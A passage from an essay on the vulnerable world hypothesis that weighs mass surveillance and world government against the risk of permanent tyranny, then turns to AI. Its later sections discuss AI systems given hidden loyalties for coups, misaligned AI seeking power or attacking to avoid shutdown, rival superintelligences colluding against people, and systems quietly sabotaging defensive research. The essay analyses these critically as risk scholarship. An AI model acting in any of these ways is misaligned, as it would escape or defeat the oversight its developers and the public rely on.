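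The figure of 8,000 may also be too high, because it should count only people who have the knowledge and materials to carry out an attack. *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* observes that catastrophic attacks seem fairly easy in theory but still haven't happened. Perhaps they are harder than they look, the people who want them are less competent, or existing precautions work better than most people think. Any of these explanations would weaken the case for watching everybody.

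Only about one in 1,000 of the people the detector flagged would be a real attacker. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Locking up everyone this detector flagged would imprison about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Investigators could look more closely before arresting anyone. If they correctly cleared 99 per cent of the innocent and confirmed 99 per cent of the attackers, about 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion and another 79 attackers would be let go.

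Because the tags record all the time, mistakes would also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each day, about 31 per cent of the world's population would come under suspicion at least once a year. Reviewing 8 million alarms a day would be feasible. At ten minutes per alarm, it would take about 240,000 officers, each working 250 days a year, which is fewer than the number of soldiers in many countries. Staying alert would be harder, because even if all 8,000 attackers acted in the same year, a typical officer would review a real one's alarm only about once in thirty years.

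Attackers would also adapt. *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* notes that image classifiers have been easy to fool, and that people planning an attack would have good reason to learn how. They might also apply for jobs in the surveillance administration, where they could ignore alarms about an accomplice or use the system to do harm. And if the system seemed to work, governments might stop preparing for the disasters it was meant to prevent. If an attack then got through, they would lack stocks of masks and plans for making vaccines quickly.

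### How the remedies could add to the danger

These calculations assume that surveillance does not change the number of attackers. Ćirković argues that it might. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and suggests that totalitarianism is one important cause of people wanting to destroy civilization.

He calls this the *Ye Wenjie effect*, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a brilliant astrophysics student, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but later recruit her to a secret military base with a powerful radio antenna. When a message from another planet urges humans to keep silent, she replies and invites the aliens to invade because she has come to despise humanity.

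Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian and makes more people want destruction, which seems to justify still more surveillance. He recommends trying to deradicalise such people and limiting the spread of totalitarian ideas, but accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

His evidence for the effect is thin. He cites scholars who have written about the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but his main example is a villain in a novel, and another leading villain in the same novel is an American billionaire whom radical ecology turned against humanity. The effect would also have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a good detector. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers to 16,000, a detector that caught 99 per cent would miss 160, still far fewer than the original 8,000. The number of attackers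 would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel that detector's benefit. If the detector caught only half the attackers, doubling their number would be enough.

Ye also illustrates the danger of state insiders, which Ćirković does not emphasise. She could betray humanity only because the state had brought her into a secret base and given her access to its transmitter, so watching ordinary citizens more closely would not have stopped her.

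A world authority might also develop the weapons itself. Tabarrok, who made the case for drawing balls faster, argues that it would need military superiority to control every state and would keep looking for destructive technologies to maintain its lead. He also argues that it would have little interest in inventions that improved ordinary people's lives. Bostrom's suggestion that the authority might keep a nuclear arsenal partly supports the worry about weapons. But an authority with no serious rivals would have less reason to race for new weapons than states have now, so the total danger might still fall.

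Tabarrok adds that abolishing borders would not end war, since the American Civil War and many other very deadly conflicts took place within one country. He also doubts that a government with the power to solve a problem would use it, as the survival of farm subsidies suggests. Bostrom says only that effective global governance could solve such problems, but by specifying "effective" he assumes much of what a real authority would have to achieve.

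Bostrom points out that better policing within countries could also make war between them worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very efficiently. If governments acquired the Panopticon before there was a reliable way to settle their disputes, they might reduce the Type-1 danger while increasing the Type-2a danger. Surveillance could also make arms treaties easier to verify, but he considers the harmful effect at least equally plausible. So the order matters, and at present states are improving their surveillance much faster than they are building global institutions.

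Other critics question the aim of making civilization secure in this way. *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) discusses vulnerability as a universal condition of human life. If this is right, surveillance could change what people are vulnerable to but not make them invulnerable. Freedom tags would make people less vulnerable to a stranger with a pathogen but more vulnerable to the officials who could watch the recordings.

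Hobson and Corry ask a more political question in the title of their 2023 article, *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* Ćirković thinks they misunderstood Bostrom in some respects. On his reading, Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. But somebody would have to judge the threat's size, and under the timing argument they would have to do so before the threat was visible.

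### The Baruch Plan

Even if a world authority would work well, states would first have to create it. They came closest to trying in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would control the world's uranium from the mine onwards, own or manage every dangerous plant, and send inspectors into every country. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

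Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which all states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then agree on controls. He also refused to give up the veto. The Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.

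Each government understandably feared the other's plan. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anybody could check whether others were building them. Most members of the United Nations were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so an authority without a veto might have looked to Stalin like an American one. Historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan that let inspectors into the Soviet Union.

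The atomic bomb was a fairly easy technology to control. At first only one country had it, and making it required uranium and enormous industrial plants, which are difficult to hide. An international authority would have had to inspect only mines and factories. Governments had just seen what the bomb did to two cities, yet they still could not agree on how to control it. Monitoring every person on Earth would require much more of them, perhaps without any comparable demonstration of the danger.

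A superpower could instead try to impose control by itself, as Bostrom mentions. For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had few of them at first, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. In the late 1940s Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control, and be prepared to carry out the threat. He thought the Soviet government would probably give way, but if it had refused, carrying out the threat would have started an atomic war, which international control was meant to prevent.

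## How a single authority can lose the ability to correct itself

Suppose Russell's threat had worked, and one international authority had taken control of atomic weapons in the late 1940s. Its monopoly would have kept any country from fighting a nuclear war against it, but also from forcing its leaders to stop if they made some other terrible mistake.

Their mistake would not necessarily have lasted forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself establish that disempowerment would be permanent. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

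### How a mistake becomes permanent

China's Great Leap Forward went through the early stages of such a failure. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government pushed peasants into huge communes, which he expected to raise harvests enormously. Local officials reported record crops because they were afraid to seem disloyal, and the state took grain that the peasants needed to eat. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. The famine killed 30 million people, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

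By 1961 other Chinese leaders had begun to retreat from the policy, and China was buying millions of tonnes of grain from Canada and Australia. If Mao had governed the world, Canadian and Australian farmers would have been living in communes too, and there would have been little grain to buy. Chinese leaders blamed the famine largely on bad weather, and nobody could have pointed to better harvests abroad to prove them wrong. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon let families farm for themselves again. If Mao had kept people like Deng out of power, the communes could have outlasted him.

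A single authority locks in a mistake only when several things go wrong together. It adopts a mistaken aim or falls under a faction's control. Critics lose their protection, no other country shows a better way, and the rulers choose successors who agree with them. If any one of these doesn't happen, people still have some chance of correcting the mistake.

An authority whose job was to prevent catastrophe would be especially tempted to silence its critics. Suppose it banned a line of research that was harmless. A biologist who wanted to prove it was safe would have to publish the details, which the authority would regard as instructions for a weapon. It might prosecute her in good faith and keep the ban.

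Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that a world government would create a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group could capture it and then never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He lists this as one of several drawbacks and does not say whether it outweighs the benefits.

### How past tyrannies ended

In his chapter, Caplan asks whether the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century ended because such governments always end, or because the world was lucky. By *totalitarian* he means governments that try to remake human behaviour completely, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Those of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians.

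Hitler fell after less than thirteen years, but only because he lost a war. Caplan finds no serious opposition to him inside Germany once he became dictator. Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had adopted it.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life. Their governments became milder only when new leaders took over, and in the Soviet Union that process ended with Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his modest reforms. Caplan concludes that the new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm these systems caused. He rejects the comforting explanation that the systems had stopped working, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

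They were unwilling largely because they knew about other countries. People elsewhere were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A government could keep its officials loyal by cutting off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind. Eventually its neighbours might be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

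A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind any rival. Stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that might bring us down".

Caplan admits that he has few cases to go on, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one. Others give more weight to the Soviet Union's economic troubles and the cost of the arms race. But the arms race was also a form of pressure from foreign rivals, so that explanation supports his main point about as well as his own does.

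Authoritarian governments, which demand obedience without trying to remake people, have lasted much longer than totalitarian ones. Many make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so comparisons with life abroad do little to weaken these governments. A permanently mistaken world authority therefore need not resemble Stalin's government.

Having several countries is not enough if they are all alike. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three tyrannies divide the world and fight each other endlessly, and their people are equally miserable. Caplan thinks such a world could be stable too. The existence of countries that lived differently threatened Stalin's successors.

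### Caplan's technologies and estimates

Caplan expects better surveillance to do less to prolong a tyranny than one might think, because the Soviet government kept a whole country afraid in its later decades by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees a greater danger to such a regime in the chance that a secret doubter will rise to the top of the ruling party, as Gorbachev did. So he worries more about technologies that solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might expose the doubters, genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of the party, and drugs might make everyone docile. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them healthy indefinitely.

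He acknowledges that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise, but the machines helped because there was an outside world to learn about.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He calls the exercise guesswork, and there is no record of past world governments to test it against. The estimates are most useful as a comparison. He thinks this outcome is 250 times as likely in a world that ends up with a single country as in one that keeps at least as many as it has now. He still gives the world with a single country a 75 per cent chance of avoiding it.

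Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. Bostrom had suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically anyway. He feared what would happen if it later went wrong and no free country was left outside it.

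The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, also fears a global tyranny that nobody could escape, and he doubts that solving the world's major problems requires a world government.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* agrees that totalitarians could take over institutions built to stop the misuse of dangerous technology. But it does not consider this particularly likely, because a regime that tried to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems, as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. If a single authority governed everyone, however, there would be no other countries to resist it.

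### Hanson on decay and competence

The economist Robin Hanson also worries about tyranny, but his *Will World Government Rot?* describes another way a world government could fail. He grants that governing on a larger scale makes trade easier, helps with problems such as global warming and can suppress wars between states. But with less outside competition, rulers are freer to fight over the spoils, silence dissent and entrench themselves, and the whole system may then slowly decay.

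Old software decays in this way. Each feature that programmers add ties together parts that used to be separate, so the next change takes more work. Eventually the owners throw the program away and write a new one. Hanson sees something similar in legal codes, ageing companies and empires. But industries with many firms keep improving even though individual firms decline, because new firms replace them.

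If a world government decayed, no other government would be ready to replace it. Decay might end a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, but it would also end any protection the tyranny had provided against dangerous technology. Hanson presents this as a question, and asks whether a very simple system made of separate parts would avoid the problem. His examples can't settle the question, because a country can reform itself many times without being discarded, and nobody has yet observed a world government.

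In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson thinks a world government of any existing kind would probably be too incompetent to last long, but he fears that *futarchy*, a system he has long advocated, might work too well. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping its residents happy might be extremely good at preventing rivals from appearing, even as its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

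Hanson's world government would constantly correct its policy mistakes, because people who bet on bad policies would lose money, but it would never correct its goal. It is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks lock-in requires terror.

### How AI could remove the remaining checks

AI may weaken the checks on a government long before anyone uses it to seize power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way for people to restrict their government, since leaders who act against the people's interests lose office. Leaders can also restrict the people, for example by limiting free speech, and they may have much better AI than their critics do.

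A democratic constitution does not prevent a world authority from losing the ability to correct itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that assist authoritarianism do not correspond to regime type. These features include merging huge collections of data, linking civilian administration to military infrastructure and leaving gaps in oversight. None of them requires especially advanced or accurate AI. A world authority that began as a democracy could acquire such systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

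Seizing power is hard because it has always required the cooperation of many people. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had the nuclear briefcases, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Popper said that even a tyrant depends in this way on his secret police and hangmen.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end it. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse. The report describes three ways this could happen:

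- A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone with access to an AI developer's systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which they would keep even after other organisations had started to use them.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

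The report recommends rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits to find hidden loyalties, and arrangements that stop any small group from having sole access to the systems. These measures would matter in any country, but a single world authority would need them most, because there would be no outside power to resist plotters who took it over.

Caplan doubted in 2008 that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to dominate the world. That is still a good objection if rivals are only a few months behind, but it is weaker if AI does research, because a lead of a few months might then become decisive. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They list takeover by the people who control superintelligent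 AI as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself.

Faster change would also weaken the ordinary means of correcting mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. At ten times the current pace, the four years between elections would bring forty years' worth of new technology. Voters could still dismiss a government, but by then it might have made several irreversible decisions.

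### How AI could make an aim last

An authority that holds power for centuries again faces the problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address this problem in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could preserve a detailed set of values for an extremely long time without losing information, and that an institution run by such systems could go on pursuing those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, they think it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

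A single authority can easily keep its stored values from changing. Suppose each of eleven copies of a record has a 1 per cent chance of an error in any given place each year, and a computer restores them all every year to whatever the majority contains. An error would survive only if at least six copies went wrong in the same place in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in two billion. Engineers call this error correction too, but it protects an aim from change without testing whether the aim is right. An institution could do this almost perfectly and still be unable to correct a mistaken aim, which is the kind of error correction fallibilists want.

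Writing down an authority's values is not enough to keep them fixed, because someone has to interpret them as circumstances change. A human court, for example, may gradually give an old law a new meaning. AI systems could avoid this by consulting an unaltered copy of an original system about each new case, or by restoring any system whose judgements had drifted. They would not age, so they would not need successors, who might reform the regime as Gorbachev did.

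All this assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably keep the aims they are given, and no developer has shown this for systems powerful enough to run a government. If the systems did not keep those aims, the original rulers might lose control, but that would do little to help everyone else. *AGI and Lock-In* also allows that an outside force could stop the institution, or that the institution could decide for good reasons to stop itself. The same methods could preserve a constitution that guaranteed free elections, but a fallibilist would want to know how people could amend that constitution if it contained a mistake.

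### Courts, elections, provinces and expiry dates

Defenders of a single authority can reasonably object that most of these arguments assume a dictatorship. A world republic could have independent courts, regular elections, self-governing provinces, and emergency powers that expire. Democracies correct many of their mistakes through such institutions, without help from foreign armies.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Members climbed fences to get in, and the 190 who reached the chamber voted unanimously to cancel the declaration. Yoon lifted martial law within hours. Although he had been commander-in-chief of the armed forces, the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and voters elected a new president in June.

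Germany also had all four safeguards in early 1933. It held its last multi-party election in March, and by July the Nazis had banned every other party. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but a parliament of Nazis renewed it in 1937. The government abolished the powers of the German states in January 1934. After the supreme court acquitted four of the five men accused of setting fire to the Reichstag, the government created a new court for treason cases.

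Written rules do not explain why South Korea's parliament could vote down martial law in 2024 while Germany's parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it in 1933. The soldiers in Seoul did not stop the vote, and many of them carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly. Hitler's stormtroopers willingly threatened members of parliament. Each safeguard should therefore be judged by what would happen if the people in charge ignored it.

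A court can only issue a judgment and rely on others to enforce it. An expiry date on the authority's power is no stronger, but it is more useful if the power ends unless a large majority renews it, because officials who keep obeying then know that they are breaking the law. Elections do a little more, because they show millions of people at once that others also want the government to go, which makes it less frightening to refuse its orders. Provinces have the best chance of surviving a determined ruler, because they can have their own police, taxes and officials.

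A province strong enough to defy a tyrant could also turn away inspectors looking for a pathogen. One possible answer is to have no central army. If twenty provinces each supplied an equal share of the authority's forces, a province that sheltered a weapons laboratory would face the other nineteen, while a tyrant would need the cooperation of most of them. This might work for a long time, but it would not protect a minority that most provinces wanted to oppress, and soldiers who served together for years might become more loyal to their commander than to their home provinces.

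It would also work only while the soldiers were people, or at least machines that the provinces really controlled. AI forces that obeyed the constitution might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts would. But the other safeguards would then depend on whoever wrote and updated the AI forces' instructions.

### Comparing the two losses

Extinction ends error correction completely, but a tyranny leaves survivors who may yet notice the mistake and escape from it. About three-quarters of Cambodia's population were still alive after three years under the Khmer Rouge, which Caplan says had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime. Then the Vietnamese army invaded and drove the regime from power. Under a world tyranny there would be no foreign army to do this, and the survivors would have to hope that their rulers quarrelled or the system decayed.

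If nobody knows whether a tyranny will last, the hope that it will end is a reason to prefer it to extinction. That reason is weaker the more likely it is that the tyranny can make itself permanent. Caplan suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and 80,000 Hours also treats a perpetual dystopia as possibly as bad as extinction or worse. How bad it would be depends on what life in it would be like. Endless torture would plainly be worse than extinction, but many people would rather live under a merely stagnant and unjust government than not live at all.

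Accepting tyranny may not save people from extinction, because a tyranny can make extinction more likely. Its officials are afraid to report bad news, and its leaders can ignore what they do hear, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that such governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, and Stalin built an atomic bomb remarkably quickly. A world tyranny might therefore suppress a weapon it feared but miss a danger it had not expected, such as a flaw in one of its own experiments.

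Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks the historical record supports moderation, because many problems that seemed intolerable were better than the cure. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while people in countries that waged total war on it often starved. Poverty differs from a threat that would doom humanity, though, because it did not threaten to kill everyone while people waited.

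## The same argument about rival AI systems

The dispute over world government also arises on a smaller scale in AI, where the rivals are companies, the states that support them and perhaps the AI systems themselves. A fallibilist would want several developers working in different ways, so that when one company's system turns out to be dangerous, people elsewhere have the knowledge and computers to expose and contain it. The objection is that a dangerous enough system might leave nobody able to do either. A single authority could prevent this by controlling all advanced AI, but everyone would then depend on systems that no outsider could check.

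### People, developers and systems that defect

A person can misuse an AI system that works as its developer intended, for example to break into a hospital's computers, help design a weapon or, if they already hold high office, stage a coup. This is Bostrom's Type-1 danger with AI as the tool. Rival systems can help by spotting the attack or repairing the damage, as long as the damage is repairable.

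A developer can neglect safety because a competitor is close behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects that making a system *aligned*, so that it reliably does what people want, would delay a company by more than three months. If its rivals are only three months behind, the company loses its lead. In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) therefore thinks it unlikely that even one of several close competitors would have an aligned system. Competition causes the danger in this case, and more competitors could make it worse. A developer without rivals could spend longer on safety, but it would also have nobody to point out its mistakes.

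A system can also act against its operators. Its training may have given it aims they did not intend, or it may carry out an assigned task in a way they would have forbidden. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a system need not be conscious or hostile to do this, because control over resources can help with many different objectives. Not every capable system will necessarily seek power, but one that does becomes a new actor that nobody decided to add, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

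These dangers need different remedies. Vetting customers does nothing about a race between developers, and a treaty between developers would not stop a system that had already escaped. Real cases also combine several causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats organisational failure, such as fragmented responsibility, as a further source of danger, and warns against reducing them all to one equation.

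### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The need for enriched uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and other countries can match the best systems within months. Chip export controls help a country keep its lead, but Kapoor and Narayanan think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of general use. Governments that wanted to do so would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and even paid access to the most capable models. They might then have to impose similar restrictions on the next powerful technology.

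Copying software costs almost nothing. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, the way a drug company can recall pills. Because copying costs so little, one system can also quickly become a large population. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could win if they coordinated against us.

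Many copies, or even many companies, may not provide many independent opinions. The AI researcher Abram Demski says in a reply on Kokotajlo's page that hundreds or thousands of leading companies would still train their systems with similar methods and data. In the earlier example, five systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of harmful aims, so all five were bad one time in 100,000. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that they all share the same flaws, in which case they are either all sound or all bad. The chance that all five are bad rises to about one in 1,000. Five systems are still much safer than one, if sound systems can contain a bad one. But if the chance of shared flaws is 50 per cent, all five are bad about one time in 20, and five systems are only twice as safe as one.

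AI may also develop faster than the institutions that have to control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this with a *capability-control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Nobody can put numbers into the formula, because neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even if the gap is widening, people may still have a comfortable margin.

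Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect institutions to have more time than this suggests. They distinguish inventing an AI method from using it throughout the economy, which they think will take decades. Factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

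AI has improved greatly since then, though organisations could still take years to change how they work. But this delay offers less protection from attackers than from unemployment because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their later essay, an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt anything. Defenders often do have to wait, since a hospital, for example, needs a budget, a contract and trained staff before it can use AI to protect its computers. Slow adoption could therefore help the attacker.

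Learning by trial and error also poses a problem. Engineers normally make a technology safer by releasing an early version and correcting what goes wrong. The online essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance* objects that nobody can safely do this with a potentially catastrophic AI, because releasing a misaligned superintelligence to find out which precautions work could cause the catastrophe.

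Weaker systems might go wrong first, however, while people can still stop them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) gives several reasons why a system might attack even with little chance of winning. It might expect its developer to shut it down anyway, want something much less ambitious than control of the world, or overestimate its chances. A failed attack would warn everyone, but the warning might not help much against a later system that was better at judging when to wait.

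### Whether one uncontrolled system could defeat many

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an uncontrolled system would have several advantages over well-behaved ones. In a passage that Max Ra quotes in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes writes that it could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also would not have to get different groups of people to work together. Its opponents would have to obey the law, so a well-behaved system could not search millions of private computers for it without permission.

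The attacker might also need to win in only one field. If defenders had a 90 per cent chance of holding out in each of five fields, such as biology and computer security, their chance of holding out in all five would be only 59 per cent. An excellent defence in one field may not make up for a poor one in another, since good computer security will not stop a pathogen.

An uncontrolled system could gain on everyone else over time if it could hide. Suppose it started with a thousandth of everyone else's resources but doubled its own every month, while everyone else took a year to double theirs. It would catch up in about eleven months. But it is hard to see how it could grow that fast unnoticed. Almost every chip, bank account and power station already belongs to somebody, and a system that stole enough of them to matter would probably make their owners suspicious.

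Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side. It assumes that whatever an uncontrolled AI could do to gain influence, a group of people with the same resources could do something equally effective. Suppose the uncontrolled AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with well-behaved AI have the other 99 per cent. If those people are divided into 99 groups with 1 per cent each, every group should by symmetry expect as much influence over the future as the uncontrolled AI gets, so together they would keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

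Christiano's argument requires only that a strategy as good as the AI's exist. It doesn't depend on people waiting to see what the AI does and then copying it, which would be useless if the AI's first move killed them. But to find such a strategy, people would have to know that the uncontrolled AI was there. They would also need AI that worked as well for them as the uncontrolled one worked for itself, so the argument is not a substitute for successful alignment.

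The argument is weakest for the most dangerous weapons, those that could kill everyone. Symmetry guarantees people their share only in a contest over a fixed total, and such a weapon would destroy that total. Suppose the uncontrolled AI threatens to do something with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and does not mind the risk. People might reasonably give up as much as a tenth of the future to prevent this, ten times what symmetry would give the AI. They could not recover that share by making the same threat, because they would be risking their own lives.

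People also want things other than influence. An AI whose only goal was to expand could put all its resources into expansion, while a human society would spend much of its income on food, schools and holidays. Over a long contest, this might shrink people's lead considerably, though with 99 times the AI's resources they could spend a lot on other things and still stay ahead. Christiano's argument is therefore encouraging about a long, open struggle, but much less so about a sudden attack.

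### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 suddenly kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He notes that people in the same scenario have cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

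He roughly estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they have caught something could cut it by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which together make an eighteenfold cut. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would be about enough to stop even measles from spreading. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. A designed pathogen might also be worse than measles.

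Buterin thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an AI from attacking if it already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would come out of such a war unharmed. The same risk might not deter an AI that expected its developer to delete it the following week.

His defences also depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security rather than leave it to systems the hostile AI controls. The AI must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To address this last problem, he recommends personal AI systems, loyal to their users, that could warn people when a more powerful system is manipulating them.

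Buterin sums up his preference as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". He complains that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a hegemon with universal surveillance could solve the problem, though Bostrom himself makes no overall judgement in favour of that remedy. Unlike Deutsch, who simply wants faster progress, Buterin would slow down superintelligent AI while speeding up defence. He thinks defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore sees trying to build one well-meaning AI hegemon as a danger in itself, since nobody could resist it if its makers had got its aims wrong.

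Kokotajlo agrees that protecting people from attack is better than hunting down attackers when there is a choice, but he thinks there often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armour would not be feasible. He also thinks power might become concentrated before anyone built the defences. The leading American companies might merge, or a misaligned AI might help its owner drive the others out of business. Even if an aligned rival survived, six months behind the leader, he fears it would lose.

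Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that six months might matter little if the attacker needed years to build factories and other physical equipment. He took this as a reason against merging all advanced AI into one project. His reply works for attacks that depend on such equipment, but not for those that need only a small laboratory or a computer network.

Other replies questioned whether AI systems would stay rivals. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and *AGI and Lock-In*, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate against people and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by betraying the others. If three systems would each get a third of the future by cooperating, people could offer one of them 80 per cent to change sides. Thane Ruthenis answered that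 people could neither enforce this bargain nor check that the AI meant to keep it. This is a serious difficulty, because rivalry between AI systems only helps people if they can rely on at least one of the systems.

Demski added that AI would itself develop the defensive technology, so misaligned systems could quietly do bad work on defences against them. Davidson proposed comparing a system's 50 most promising ideas for defence with those of human experts, since it would be suspicious if the AI had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle much, because even if some employees concluded that the system was working against them, others would think it had made a reasonable choice, and they might never agree to shut it down. Popper wanted citizens to be able to dismiss a bad government without first agreeing on everything it had done wrong, and a company has no comparable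 safeguard if it can switch off its AI only after everyone agrees that it is malicious.

### Permanent prevention and recovery

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Annika Hallensleben and colleagues describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages AI carefully, because AI keeps improving and organisations have growing reasons to use it for important work. After that, they think it very likely that people would face a threat of losing control at some point. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

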